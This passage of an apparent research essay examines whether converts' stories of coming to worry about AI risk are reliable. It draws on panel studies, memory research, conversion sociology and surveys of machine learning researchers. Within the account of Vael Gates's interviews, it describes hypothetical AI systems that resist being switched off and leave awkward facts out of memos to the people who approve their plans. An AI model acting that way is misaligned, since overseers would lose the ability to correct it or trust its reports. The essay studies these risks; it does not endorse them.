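A panel study questions the same people before and after an event, so researchers can compare their answers without asking them to remember or imagine anything. Political scientists were questioning about 6,000 Americans every four weeks when, on 30 May 2024, a New York jury convicted Trump of falsifying business records. The verdict came partway through a round, after 38% of the panel had answered.

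Among people who had backed Trump in the previous round, those who answered after the verdict were 1.5 percentage points more likely to back him than those who answered before it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that the conviction had changed his support.

Answers to the change question gave a very different impression. After the verdict, 60.5% of these prior supporters said it made them much more likely to vote for Trump, and only 2.2% said it made them less likely. Nearly all who said "much more likely" continued to back him, compared with 89% of those who said the verdict had no effect. If the verdict had caused that gap, it would have increased Trump's support by about six points. But his most loyal supporters would have backed him anyway, and they were probably the most inclined to say "much more likely".

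In the round before the verdict, the researchers also asked people how they would vote if the jury convicted Trump and how they would vote if it acquitted him. About 10% of his supporters said they would vote for him only if he was acquitted, which suggested that a conviction would reduce his support in this group by eight to ten points. In other polls that asked voters to imagine a conviction, Trump went on average from one point ahead to six points behind, according to Good Morning America.

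The 10% of Trump's prior supporters who said they would drop him over a conviction did not do so when the jury convicted him. Just before the verdict, about 66% of them backed him, compared with 94% of his other prior supporters, and the gap was practically the same afterwards. They had also been less likely to back him in earlier rounds. So they were mostly weak supporters to begin with, and they seem to have used the counterfactual question to express how strongly they supported him, which the question was meant to prevent.

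The researchers asked people to predict how they would vote after something that hadn't happened yet, whereas a convert would have to say what they would think now if something in their past had never happened. The convert's question might be easier, since converts know how they reacted to the real event. The panel study doesn't show whether it is, because the researchers didn't ask supporters this kind of question after the verdict.

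### Three methods, different quantities

The change question, the counterfactual question and the panel could disagree even if everyone answered perfectly, because they don't all measure the same thing. Suppose a voter would have a 90% chance of backing Trump if the jury acquitted him and an 80% chance if it convicted him. Before the verdict, she thinks a conviction is 70% likely. If her attitude reflects what she expects, her chance of backing him at that point is 83% (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 90). When the jury convicts him, the panel records a drop of 3 points, from 83% to 80%. A perfectly answered counterfactual question records a drop of 10 points, because it compares the 80% with the 90% chance she would have had after an acquittal.

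In general, if p is the probability she gave to the event beforehand and nothing else changes, the panel measures

Y(1) − [p × Y(1) + (1 − p) × Y(0)] = (1 − p) × [Y(1) − Y(0)]

The better a researcher predicted an event, the less her view changes when it happens. Asking her afterwards whether her view changed asks for the direction of the change that the panel measures. A counterfactual question asks for the full difference between her view given the event and the view she would have held without it, including any change she had already made because she expected the event.

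This doesn't explain why the change question and the panel gave different results for Trump's conviction. The researchers looked separately at supporters who hadn't expected a conviction. For them, p was presumably low, so the panel should have picked up most of any effect, but it showed none. The two methods were also meant to measure the same quantity, yet 60% of supporters reported a large boost that didn't appear in the panel data.

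The formula does matter for interpreting what converts say about AI systems. Suppose two researchers would be equally worried today, and equally unworried if language models had stopped improving in 2019. One had expected since 2019 that the models would keep getting better, so she became worried gradually, and ChatGPT hardly affected her. The other, like Carlini, had thought the models were toys and was astonished. If asked what changed their minds, the second will mention the models and the first may not, even though her worry depends just as much on progress in AI. When researchers credit a capability shock, the reason may therefore be as much that they failed to predict it as that their worry depends on it.

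### Are scientists like partisans?

None of these studies asked scientists about a technical view. The panel study raised the possibility that counterfactual questions might work better where people's attitudes are less settled than they are about Trump, but did not test it.

There are reasons to expect AI researchers to answer more accurately than voters. They presumably have less invested in a view about AI than Republicans have in Trump, and people without a party gave more sensible answers in Barari and colleagues' survey. Many converts also really did change their minds. Carlini's old talks show that he used to doubt what language models could do, so we don't need to ask him which way his view changed. Errors about the direction of a change, which Graham and Coppock found, are therefore less of a concern with converts than the question of how much each influence contributed.

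However, response substitution also happens outside party politics. Gal and Rucker found it among consumers, and it seems to need only an opinion that someone is keen to express. Converts are often very keen to express theirs, and many give their accounts in order to warn people. If we ask a worried researcher whether *Human Compatible* made them more worried, they may say yes because they are worried and think it is a good book. A researcher who thinks the fear is silly may say the book made them less worried, to show that they didn't think much of it. If we asked the worried researcher about five books, they might say yes to all five, though only one had any effect. Interviewers have asked machine learning researchers similar questions about whether something changed their minds.

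The question people usually ask converts, "which argument convinced you?", is worse in some ways. It assumes that exactly one argument convinced them, so someone who was moved by a colleague or a new model has no natural way to answer. It is also easy to answer with the argument they now find most convincing instead. Anna would be doing this in the restaurant story if she told us about the inspection record when we had asked about the friend.

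### Asking converts a counterfactual question

Graham and Coppock's method suggests replacing "which argument convinced you?" with a pair of questions:

1. From 0 to 100, how likely do you think it is that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe in the next thirty years?
2. Suppose you had never come across the argument that we may be unable to control machines more intelligent than ourselves, but the rest of your life had gone as it did. What number would you have given?

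If someone answers the first question with an estimate of 20, and the second by saying it would have been 15 without the argument, they believe the argument raised it by 5 points. The second question can also be asked about ChatGPT, or about a colleague who raised the subject. The order matters because people should say how worried they are before they say why. They can also answer that an argument made no difference without having to call it a bad one.

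Barari and colleagues warn that people may anchor their second answer on their first, or repeat it out of laziness, and suggest putting the two questions further apart in a survey. In Graham and Coppock's survey about Trump's first impeachment, 72% of respondents gave exactly the same answer to both questions. Many of them may have been right that the news hadn't affected them, but they are hard to distinguish from respondents who weren't paying attention.

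Credit is harder to assign when two causes work together. Suppose a researcher became worried because of the argument about control and because ChatGPT persuaded them that such machines might arrive soon. They now answer 20. Without the argument, they would have said 5, because they would have seen no reason to fear powerful machines. Without ChatGPT, they would also have said 5, because they would have thought the machines were centuries away. Each cause gets credit for 15 points, or 30 in total, but if they would also have said 5 with neither, their answer rose by only 15. If instead either cause alone would have worried them just as much, removing just one would make no difference, and neither would get any credit. An interviewer can detect both patterns by also asking what the person would think if they had come across neither.

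The first pattern matters most to people trying to persuade others. If the argument worked only in combination with ChatGPT, it might have failed completely in 2019 and might still fail with a colleague who thinks progress is about to stall.

Graham and Coppock stress that the difference between the two answers measures what people believe about the effect, and that these beliefs can be wrong. A researcher who doesn't realise that a friend's enthusiasm affected them will say they would have been just as worried without the friend. And to imagine their opinion without the argument, most people will probably start from what they remember thinking before they heard it.

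## How do stories of changing one's mind get shaped afterwards?

People often remember an old opinion as closer to their present one than it was, so a real change seems small or disappears. Sometimes they remember it as further away, so a small change seems large. Either mistake would distort both a convert's answer to the counterfactual question and their ordinary story of how they came to worry.

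### Forgetting the old opinion

In 1973 the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman published an experiment on high school students, which PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes* retells. The students gave their opinions on social issues, including whether to bus children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the experimenters had students who agreed with one another about busing discuss it in groups. Each group included a student who was secretly working for the experimenters and brought arguments for the other side. Students who had opposed busing became much less opposed, and students who had favoured it ended up, on average, against it.

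The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original answers, and warned them that they would check. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered accurately. Those who had taken part remembered answers close to their new opinions, and on average the former supporters of busing remembered having opposed it. Nisbett and Wilson, who discussed the experiment in a 1977 article, found it striking that no student reported that the discussion had changed their position. Most said that it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought.

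These students would not have appeared in a collection of stories about changing one's mind, because they didn't know they had changed theirs. Some machine learning researchers may likewise have picked up their worry from colleagues and now believe they always had it.

People's memories of their own opinions also tend to shift over years toward what they currently think. The political scientist Gregory Markus used a panel study that had followed American high school students and their parents since 1965. In 1973, participants placed themselves on seven-point scales on issues such as the legal status of marijuana and whether the government should guarantee jobs. In 1982, interviewers asked 1,135 of the former students and 898 of the parents for their current positions and where they would have placed themselves in 1973. Markus reported in 1986 that on most issues, their memories of 1973 depended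 more on what they thought in 1982 than on what they had said in 1973. This tendency was stronger among the parents.

In an article on how people predict and recall changes in their own attitudes, Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) note that public opinion researchers commonly find people's political positions to be unstable over time. They also describe an older finding by Philip Converse that some people's answers to survey questions vary almost at random, as if they had no real attitude to report. Many machine learning researchers may have been in that state about AI catastrophe ten years ago. If so, they barely had an opinion to remember, and when they try to recall it now, they will tend to substitute their present one.

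### Remembering too much change

In 1984, the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross showed the opposite error. They offered university students a course to improve their study skills, and everyone who signed up began by rating their own skills. They then randomly assigned some of the students to take the course and put the others on a waiting list. Three weeks later, they asked both groups to recall their original ratings.

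Students who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower beforehand than they actually had, while students on the waiting list did not. The course did not improve grades, but the students who took it expected to do better in their exams, and about six months later they remembered their grades for that term as better than they were. They had presumably expected the course to help, and remembering a worse starting point allowed them to believe that it had.

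Ross later proposed that both errors arise because people seldom recall an old opinion directly. They start from what they think now and consider whether anything has happened to change it. If nothing comes to mind, they assume that they always thought so. If they believe that something did change their mind, they infer that their old opinion was different, and often exaggerate the difference. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their judgements, since here too people reason from a general theory and mistake the result for a memory.

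People who came to worry about AI risk believe that something changed their minds, so they are more likely to exaggerate the change than to understate it, at least on the main point. A researcher who was only mildly doubtful in 2018 may remember having thought the subject ridiculous. A sharper contrast also makes the story better and more persuasive, because readers may trust a former scoffer more than someone who always worried.

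Moving from one side of a question to the other may make the exaggeration worse. In experiments with 2,880 participants in total, *Perceiving Attitude Change* found that people judge a switch from against to for as a bigger change than an equally large shift on one side. By that rule, someone who goes from slightly doubtful to slightly worried will seem to have changed more than someone who goes the same distance from worried to very worried. The experiments tested how people judge a shift in someone's attitude, so applying the result to how converts judge their own past is an extrapolation.

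Converts can also make the first error, about the parts of their view that they don't think changed. Suppose a long argument with a friend in 2021 convinced a researcher that nobody knows how to control machines more capable than people, and trying ChatGPT in late 2022 convinced her that such machines might arrive soon. The second change was more dramatic, and she may later assume that she had always accepted the point about control. Her account would then credit ChatGPT with the whole change and leave out the friend.

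Few researchers who changed their minds have described checking their memories against old records, as Carlini did. Details can also shift between tellings, as some did in Bengio's and Hinton's accounts.

### Stories learned from a group

Sociologists of religion have struggled with a similar problem for much longer. Their theories of why people adopt a new faith depend mostly on converts' own accounts, and the sociologist McKinnon complains that his field has used these accounts as data while taking little interest in them as stories.

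James Beckford, who had studied Jehovah's Witnesses in Britain, argued in 1978 that converts learn from the group they join how to tell the story of their conversion. The Witnesses talked about reading, asking questions and slowly coming to see that the teachings were true. They seldom described a sudden experience of God. The Watch Tower Society, which directs the movement, presents its own history similarly, as a gradual discovery of the truth through Bible study. In a church that expects its members to be born again, people more often recall a single overwhelming moment. Some of this difference may be real, since churches probably differ in whom they attract and how they treat them. But we should not take a calm, studious account as a sign that study changed the person's mind, because the Witnesses' accounts were calm and studious too.

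Snow and Machalek (1983) went further in *The Convert as a Social Type*, arguing that new believers are best recognised by how they talk. Snow had spent a year and a half as a participant observer among American members of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement, and noticed that some members talked and reasoned quite differently from others. One mark of the committed members was biographical reconstruction, or retelling one's past to fit one's new beliefs. A former hippie said he had been "totally blind to my actual condition, which was miserable". A couple said they had only thought they were happily married.

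Snow and Machalek report that the members' stories often contained exaggerations and even invented events. They thought the members were sincerely reinterpreting their past in light of what they now believed, not committing fraud. They add that everyone does this to some degree, but that religious converts do it much more because the conversion affects how they see everything else. However, the evidence for the inventions is Snow's own acquaintance with the members, which is weaker than Markus's dated answers.

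An account that says "I was wrong before" isn't always a reconstruction, either. The hippie may really have been miserable. Carlini's account of his old beliefs about language models also takes the form "then I thought, now I know", and both his talks and the later models support it.

### Heirich's comparison group

Even an accurate story can mislead if nobody knows how common the experiences in it are. In the 1970s social scientists usually explained religious conversion by stress, upbringing or the influence of friends, because the converts they talked to had troubled lives, pious childhoods and believing friends. But many people who never convert have those too.

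Max Heirich tested these explanations in 1977 on Catholics who had joined the Pentecostal movement within their church. Snow and Machalek report that he counted people as converts if they said they belonged to the movement and had received the baptism of the Holy Spirit, an experience central to it. He also questioned Catholics from similar backgrounds who had not joined.

Heirich's comparison of converts with people who had not joined the movement weakened the usual explanations for conversion. Both groups reported stress, at rates too similar for it to explain who joined. Upbringing also explained little. Friends and acquaintances in the movement did make a difference, but mainly for people who were already looking for religious answers. If Heirich had studied only the converts, he could have used real quotations from them to support the usual account that people turn to God in times of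 trouble. He also suspected that converts had exaggerated how sinful they used to be, because this made the conversion seem more powerful.

Not every comparison has matched his. Ullman (1979), in *Change of Mind or Heart*, found that religious converts reported more stressful and traumatic childhoods than people who had not converted. But the converts' new faith had given them reason to see their childhoods as unhappy, so without an independent check, the result could reflect either real unhappiness or biographical reconstruction. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) compared spiritual converts with people who had changed religiously in less dramatic ways and people who had not changed. The two groups that had changed differed from the third in the earlier experiences they reported, but not strongly from each other. So the experiences that people put at the centre of a conversion story may be just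 as common among those whose faith changed less dramatically.

The most prominent theory of conversion, according to Snow and Phillips in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, had similar trouble. John Lofland and Rodney Stark proposed it in 1965 after observing the early American followers of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. It listed conditions for conversion, beginning with strain in a person's life and ending with friendship and constant contact with believers. Later tests found serious problems, especially with the conditions about what a person was like beforehand, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. Greil and Rudy, in *What Have We Learned from Process Models*, reviewed studies of groups ranging from Mormons to a UFO cult and concluded that only the friendships and the contact seemed indispensable. Even this conclusion needs a comparison with people who did not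 join. If everyone who joins a group has friends in it, friends may be necessary for joining, but we still don't know how many people with friends in the group stayed out.

### How far scientists resemble religious converts

Heirich's lesson about comparison groups applies unchanged to scientists, because it concerns method. The findings of Beckford and of Snow and Machalek apply less well.

The Buddhist movement Nichiren Shoshu told its members that they represented it at work, at home and at play, and its leaders followed up new recruits closely. Researchers who worry about AI have online forums, conferences and some common employers, but no body that teaches them what to say about their past. Their change of view is also narrower, because coming to think that AI may be dangerous does not usually require them to reinterpret unrelated parts of their lives, such as their marriages.

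AI researchers also keep better records. Their papers, talks and posts are dated, so anyone can compare a researcher's account of 2019 with what the researcher wrote in 2019. Many of them cite the release of ChatGPT, a public event with a known date, whereas an outsider cannot verify a baptism of the Holy Spirit. A researcher can still be wrong about how much the release influenced them.

Many worried researchers would not count as converts in the religious sense by Snow and Machalek's other tests, which include explaining everything by a single cause and refusing to compare the new belief with anything else. One Nichiren Shoshu member, for example, bristled when a newcomer likened the group's recruiting to that of the Hare Krishnas. Hinton, by contrast, builds his case on a comparison between GPT-4 and the brain, and Carlini ranks extinction below fraud and state surveillance among his worries.

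Educated people with good arguments can also reshape their past. Snow and Machalek took some of their examples of conversion from politics, including the writers Arthur Koestler and Ignazio Silone describing how they became communists. Koestler remembered the universe falling into a pattern like the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, with an answer to every question. He had become a communist by reading, and might have said that arguments convinced him. Scientists have reshaped their pasts as well.

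### Einstein and the Michelson–Morley experiment

Nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it, but found no sign of it. Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity made the ether unnecessary. For decades textbooks taught that he had devised the theory in response to the experiment.

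In a 1969 article, the historian of science Gerald Holton examined the story that Michelson's "crucial" experiment led Einstein to relativity. Einstein's own recollections varied. At a dinner in California in 1931, he generously praised Michelson, who was there, aged 78, for work that had prompted the ideas from which relativity grew, but he did not quite claim that the experiment had influenced him. In 1950 he told the physicist Robert Shankland that he had heard of the experiment only after 1905, or he would have mentioned it in his paper. Two years later he told Shankland that he wasn't sure when he had first heard of it, and supposed that he had simply taken the result for granted. In a 1954 letter he wrote that it had not influenced him considerably and that he could not remember whether he had known of it in 1905.

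Holton concluded that the experiment played at most a small, indirect part. He thought the textbook story had lasted because teachers and philosophers liked to show theories growing out of experiments. But in an 1899 letter that historians published later, in the 1980s, Einstein mentioned reading a paper by the physicist Wilhelm Wien that discussed the experiment among others. So he had very probably known about it for years, and what he told Shankland in 1950 was wrong. According to a Japanese physicist's notes, Einstein also said in a 1922 lecture in Kyoto that Michelson's result had set him on the path to relativity, though translators disagree about that passage.

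Einstein had no obvious reason to mislead Shankland, and he was describing the most important work of his life. The letter shows he was wrong about what he had read. It doesn't settle whether the reading influenced him, and historians still disagree. People who came to worry about AI risk are usually looking back a few years, while Einstein was looking back nearly fifty, so their memories ought to be better. But they too may be able to establish what they had read by a certain date and not how it influenced them.

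### The researchers an argument did not move

Even if every convert could remember and say exactly what changed their mind, their stories would be a poor guide to which arguments work, because people who heard an argument and didn't change their minds rarely have a story to tell. Heirich, for example, had to seek out Catholics who had not become Pentecostals to compare with those who had.

In a made-up example, a field has 1,000 researchers, and 100 of them become worried about AI risk over several years. Each names one thing that changed their mind, and all of them are right. Most of the field has heard the argument that people may be unable to control machines more intelligent than themselves, but far fewer have seen a private demonstration of a new AI system or had a long conversation with a worried colleague.

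| What the converts name | Researchers who encountered it | Converts who name it | Share of all converts | Share of those who encountered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The argument about control | 900 | 60 | 60% | 7% |
| A private demonstration | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| A long talk with a worried colleague | 50 | 10 | 10% | 20% |

Converts would cite the argument about control twice as often as the demonstration and six times as often as the conversation. But the argument persuaded only 7% of the people who heard it, compared with 30% for the demonstration and 20% for the conversation. It led only because more people heard it. Converts' answers can show how many people each one persuaded, but working out the rates also requires the number who heard it, which converts can't supply.

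The demonstration may also be less persuasive than it looks. Researchers who are already half worried may be more likely to ask to see it, or their hosts may choose to show it to people who seem receptive. To measure its effect properly, someone would have to decide at random who sees it, as Conway and Ross did with their course.

Some of the converts may be wrong about what convinced them. In the example, 100 researchers never heard the argument about control. Suppose 10 of them became worried anyway, because of a demonstration or a colleague, and the other 90 converts came from the 900 who did hear it. Then one researcher in ten became worried in each group. If the groups were otherwise alike, the argument would seem to have made no difference, even though 60 people sincerely say it convinced them. They might have become worried because of something else, such as the general progress of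 AI, and then picked out the best argument they knew. We can only find this out by comparing the researchers who heard the argument with those who never did.

In the real field, there may be few researchers left who haven't heard the argument about control, since popular books have covered it for more than a decade. In the example, 900 researchers remain unworried after the 100 converts change their minds, and 810 of those 900 have already heard the argument. If a persuader collected the converts' stories and repeated their favourite argument to the unworried researchers, nine in ten would have already heard it and stayed unconvinced.

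## What have interviews and ratings by machine learning researchers measured?

To learn about researchers who weren't persuaded as well as those who were, someone has to put the same argument to many people, whatever they already think, and record each response. Vael Gates, who hoped to interest more machine learning researchers in AI safety, did this in February and March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT's release.

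### Ninety-seven conversations

According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from submissions to two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and found the other five through recommendations. About two-thirds worked in universities, and 38 were PhD students. The researchers who agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes may have been more curious about the subject than those who declined.

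Gates first described ten years of progress in AI, then asked whether and when AI systems might be able to do every job that people now do. Gates then made two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, an instruction that people don't know how to turn into a mathematical goal. The second was that these systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off, whatever their goals. For example, an AI executive that needs human approval for its plans may do better by leaving awkward facts out of its memos.

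Fifty-five interviewees called the first argument valid at some point, and 55 said the same of the second. But 58 called the first argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 people must have said both, and at least 15 did so for the second. Some may have changed their minds during the conversation, and others may have been thinking aloud or accepting only part of the argument. The analysts counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it.

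Thirty of the 55 people who accepted the first argument had not heard of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. So a researcher could hear the argument for the first time and find it sound within the hour. But accepting the argument does not necessarily mean worrying about AI risk. Seventeen interviewees said they worried more about people misusing AI, and eleven said other large dangers facing humanity were worse.

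About a fifth of the interviewees thought that AI of this kind would never exist, most often because they couldn't see how the current state of the field would lead to it. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates concludes that expecting advanced AI is roughly a prerequisite for worrying about it. This fits the suggestion that many researchers had to be surprised by what AI could do before an argument they already knew could worry them. The interviews don't prove this, because they can't show what these people thought after seeing better models.

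Some interviewees who didn't want to work on alignment told Gates what would interest them, such as examples of the problem in existing systems. They were predicting their own reactions, and may have been as wrong as Trump's supporters were when they predicted theirs before his conviction.

### What the interviewees said about their own change

In the later interviews, Gates asked people whether they had changed their minds about anything during the conversation. At the end of July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees to ask whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had led them to take any new actions in their work.

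| What interviewees reported | Yes | Share | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| They changed their mind during the interview | 24 of 58 | 41% | 39 people with no recorded answer |
| The interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs | 42 of 82 | 51% | 11 people whom Gates didn't email, and 4 who didn't reply |
| The interview led them to do something new at work | 12 of 82 | 15% | The same 15 people |

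Gates and Maheen Shermohammed, who analysed the interviews, warn that 41% is too high because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they were frustrated with the conversation. If none of the 39 people without an answer had changed their minds, the share would be 25%. The true figure is probably between 25% and 41%.

The follow-up email got replies from 95% of those who received it, but it relied on change questions that were vaguer than the ones Graham and Coppock tested. Voters asked about Roy Moore knew which opinion the pollster meant, whereas Gates asked about "your beliefs", so someone who left the interview more convinced that the danger was imaginary could truthfully say yes.

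Among people who had accepted the first argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of everyone else, which suggests that "lasting effect" did not simply mean more worry. Gates and Shermohammed suggest that unconvinced people also found the conversation interesting. Many who accepted the argument may also have done so before they met Gates, and so had less to change.

Oddly, of the 13 people who had told Gates they might be interested in alignment research, 11 answered the question about new actions, and none had done anything new. The 12 people who had done something new had all either said they weren't interested in alignment research or not answered that question. These numbers are small, but they give little reason to use researchers' expressed interest to predict what they will do.

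Gates found that people who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect months later, with a correlation of 0.49 among the 50 people who answered both questions. People's views on the two arguments and on when advanced AI might arrive did not predict a lasting effect, and hardly anything else did. Gates recommends asking people at the end of a conversation whether they have changed their minds, as a "litmus test".

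The correlation may overstate how well the test works, because the same person gave both answers to the same interviewer. Someone who enjoyed the conversation, or likes to be polite, may say yes both times. Seven of the 19 people who had told Gates they hadn't changed their minds later reported a lasting effect. Perhaps they kept thinking about the conversation, or perhaps they meant only that it was memorable.

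Gates also had no comparison group. Some researchers who never spoke to Gates must have changed their views between February and July 2022, and without knowing how many, we can't tell how much of the reported change the interviews caused. We also can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of an hour of friendly attention.

### Saying never, then giving a date

The transcripts contain some evidence of changed views that doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. Thirty interviewees said at some point that advanced AI would never happen, but nine of them also estimated when it would happen. Two of the nine expected it within 50 years, three in 50 to 200 years, and four in more than 200 years. Gates and Shermohammed checked four of the nine transcripts and found that the estimate came later in the conversation, as we would expect if the person had changed their mind.

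This is like a small panel study, with both opinions on record in the interviewee's own words, but the evidence is thin. Gates and Shermohammed report the order of the statements for only four people. They also admit that the interviews defined advanced AI loosely, so someone might have said "never" about a conscious machine and "in a century" about one that could do every job. And someone who moves from "never" to "in more than 200 years" has hardly changed their view, since people who gave such distant dates were about as uninterested in alignment research as those who said "never". This leaves five people out of thirty whose change would matter much in practice.

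Any change of view among the nine was about whether advanced AI will come, not whether it will be dangerous. The transcripts also can't show why their answers changed. Gates's account of recent progress may have persuaded them, or they may never have thought about the question before. Gates had the impression that people new to the question were the most likely to revise their answers.

Eighty-three of the interviewees agreed to share anonymous transcripts. Someone who hadn't seen the self-reports could mark every place in these transcripts where a person's answer shifts, then check whether the people who said they had changed their minds are the ones whose answers shifted. The original coding was too rough for this because one person did most of it, knowing what the project was looking for, and nobody checked all of it.

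### Rating eight introductions to AI safety

In a pilot study, Gates and Collin Burns asked roughly 28 researchers, randomly selected from authors at three machine learning conferences in 2021, to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

*More is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, scored highest overall. A talk by Gates about the interviews came next, followed by an essay by Sam Bowman urging researchers who work on language to take AI safety seriously. John Schulman's answers to common arguments about alignment and an essay by Stuart Russell scored in the middle. Paul Christiano's talk on alignment research and Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment might be hard scored lower, and a talk by the philosopher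 Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power scored lowest. In their comments, the researchers asked for evidence and for authors from their own field, and they disliked philosophical arguments and a focus on human extinction.

Gates and Burns noted that the three lowest-rated works were favourites among people who already cared about AI safety. They concluded that these people are poor judges of what machine learning researchers will like.

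But the ratings don't show which work persuaded anyone, because Gates and Burns didn't ask how worried the researchers were before and after. In his posts, Steinhardt argues that AI systems can change in kind as they grow, and he hardly mentions alignment. A researcher could agree with all of this and be no more worried than before. Carlsmith argued directly that AI could cause a catastrophe, so sceptics were bound to disagree with him more. A low agreement score partly measures how far the author's view is from the reader's, and a text can only change a reader's mind if their views differ.

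Seeing who had written each work may also have affected the researchers' scores, since they had said they wanted to hear from people in their own field. Gates's talk is a partial exception. It came second although Gates was not an AI researcher, but the raters probably knew Gates was running the study.

### Does the better-rated message persuade more?

Advertisers and health officials also ask people to rate messages before choosing which to use. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons in which people had rated how persuasive two messages were and researchers had measured how well each one persuaded. The higher-rated message was more persuasive in only 58% of cases, a difference from chance that was not statistically significant.

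Defenders of ratings cite seemingly contrary evidence from *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007). Dillard, Weber and Vail combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude toward what it recommended. They concluded that ratings are valuable for choosing messages.

O'Keefe replied that both findings can be true because they concern different questions. The correlation shows that people who rate a message highly tend to hold the attitude it recommends, but it doesn't show that messages with high ratings change more attitudes. In a made-up example, six researchers, each representing many similar people, are randomly assigned to read essay A or essay B, three to each. Each then rates the essay from 1 to 7 and their own worry about AI from 0 to 100.

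| | Rating | Worry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Essay A, first reader | 6 | 50 |
| Essay A, second reader | 5 | 40 |
| Essay A, third reader | 4 | 30 |
| **Essay A, average** | **5** | **40** |
| Essay B, first reader | 5 | 55 |
| Essay B, second reader | 4 | 45 |
| Essay B, third reader | 3 | 35 |
| **Essay B, average** | **4** | **45** |

Among the readers of each essay, those who rated it higher are more worried, and the correlation between rating and worry across all six people is 0.66. But essay A has the higher average rating, while essay B left its readers more worried, so someone who used ratings to pick the more persuasive essay would pick the wrong one.

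O'Keefe suggested a reason for such correlations. A smoker who already plans to quit will probably find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing, and later quit, even if the advertisement made no difference. Someone determined to keep smoking will call the same advertisement stupid. The rating then depends more on the smoker than on the advertisement. Likewise, a researcher who is already half worried about AI may find almost any essay on the subject convincing.

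Most of this research concerns topics such as smoking and safe sex, and ratings might work better for technical essays. But Gates and Burns's ratings were an even less direct measure of persuasiveness than O'Keefe's, because raters said whether they liked a text and agreed with it, not whether it would persuade anyone.

### Measuring views before and after reading

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field measured change by asking people the same questions twice. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in a fellowship on the subject in Cambridge.

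Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale. Field had based the statements on objections that the language model Claude picked out from 42 of Gates's interviews. Each participant then read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about technology and came from the Russell essay that Gates and Burns had used, a well-known warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of AI in the near future. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, didn't mention catastrophe and served as a baseline.

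Participants rated Russell's passage the most convincing, but their views hardly changed whichever passage they read. They became slightly more concerned on average, though Field could not rule out chance. So a passage can be rated the most convincing without being detectably better at changing minds, as O'Keefe's review would lead us to expect.

Field suggests that experts have settled worldviews and may get defensive when someone challenges them. Other possible explanations are that the reading took less than five minutes and that people who have just answered a question may repeat their answer to be consistent. Only 87 participants reached the second round, about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a small effect. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a short extract will change an expert's mind immediately, but it can't show which argument is best or what effect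 a whole book might have.

### Do sceptics lack familiarity with the arguments?

Field also asked participants how well they knew certain ideas in AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Gates's second argument uses this idea. Sixty-three percent of participants had at most heard of it. Twenty-one percent said they knew it well or fairly well, though the article's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it.

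People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23) or that we can always switch off a badly behaved AI (−0.30). Field infers that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, and that explaining the basic concepts would be a good place to start. Gates found that interviewees who had heard of AI safety were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments.

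We would also see this correlation between knowing AI safety terms and worrying about AI if worry led people to read about AI safety. Someone alarmed by ChatGPT may look up the subject and learn the term "instrumental convergence" a month later. If so, teaching colleagues the term wouldn't alarm them. Field asked everyone only once what they knew, so the survey can't show whether the knowledge or the worry came first. The safety researchers probably strengthen the correlation too, because they know the terms and worry more than the others.

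The correlation of −0.23 is also weak. Familiarity with the idea accounts for about 5% of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated. It had almost no relation to whether participants thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Seventy-seven percent agreed they should, including many who barely knew the terms. People can also have an idea without knowing its name. About half of the participants expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, though most of them were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence.

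A survey of a different audience suggests that information matters more to people who haven't heard it before. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answered the same questions before and after a talk, a conversation and a question session. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something nearly as bad rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among those who called themselves experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it.

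The audience had chosen to attend and was already far more worried than most people, and there was no comparison group. They answered the second time right after the event, so we don't know whether the change lasted. The experts were self-described and may not have been machine learning researchers. Still, if most machine learning researchers have already heard the case, the result is discouraging for people trying to persuade them.

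## Do the dates fit the accounts of Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton?

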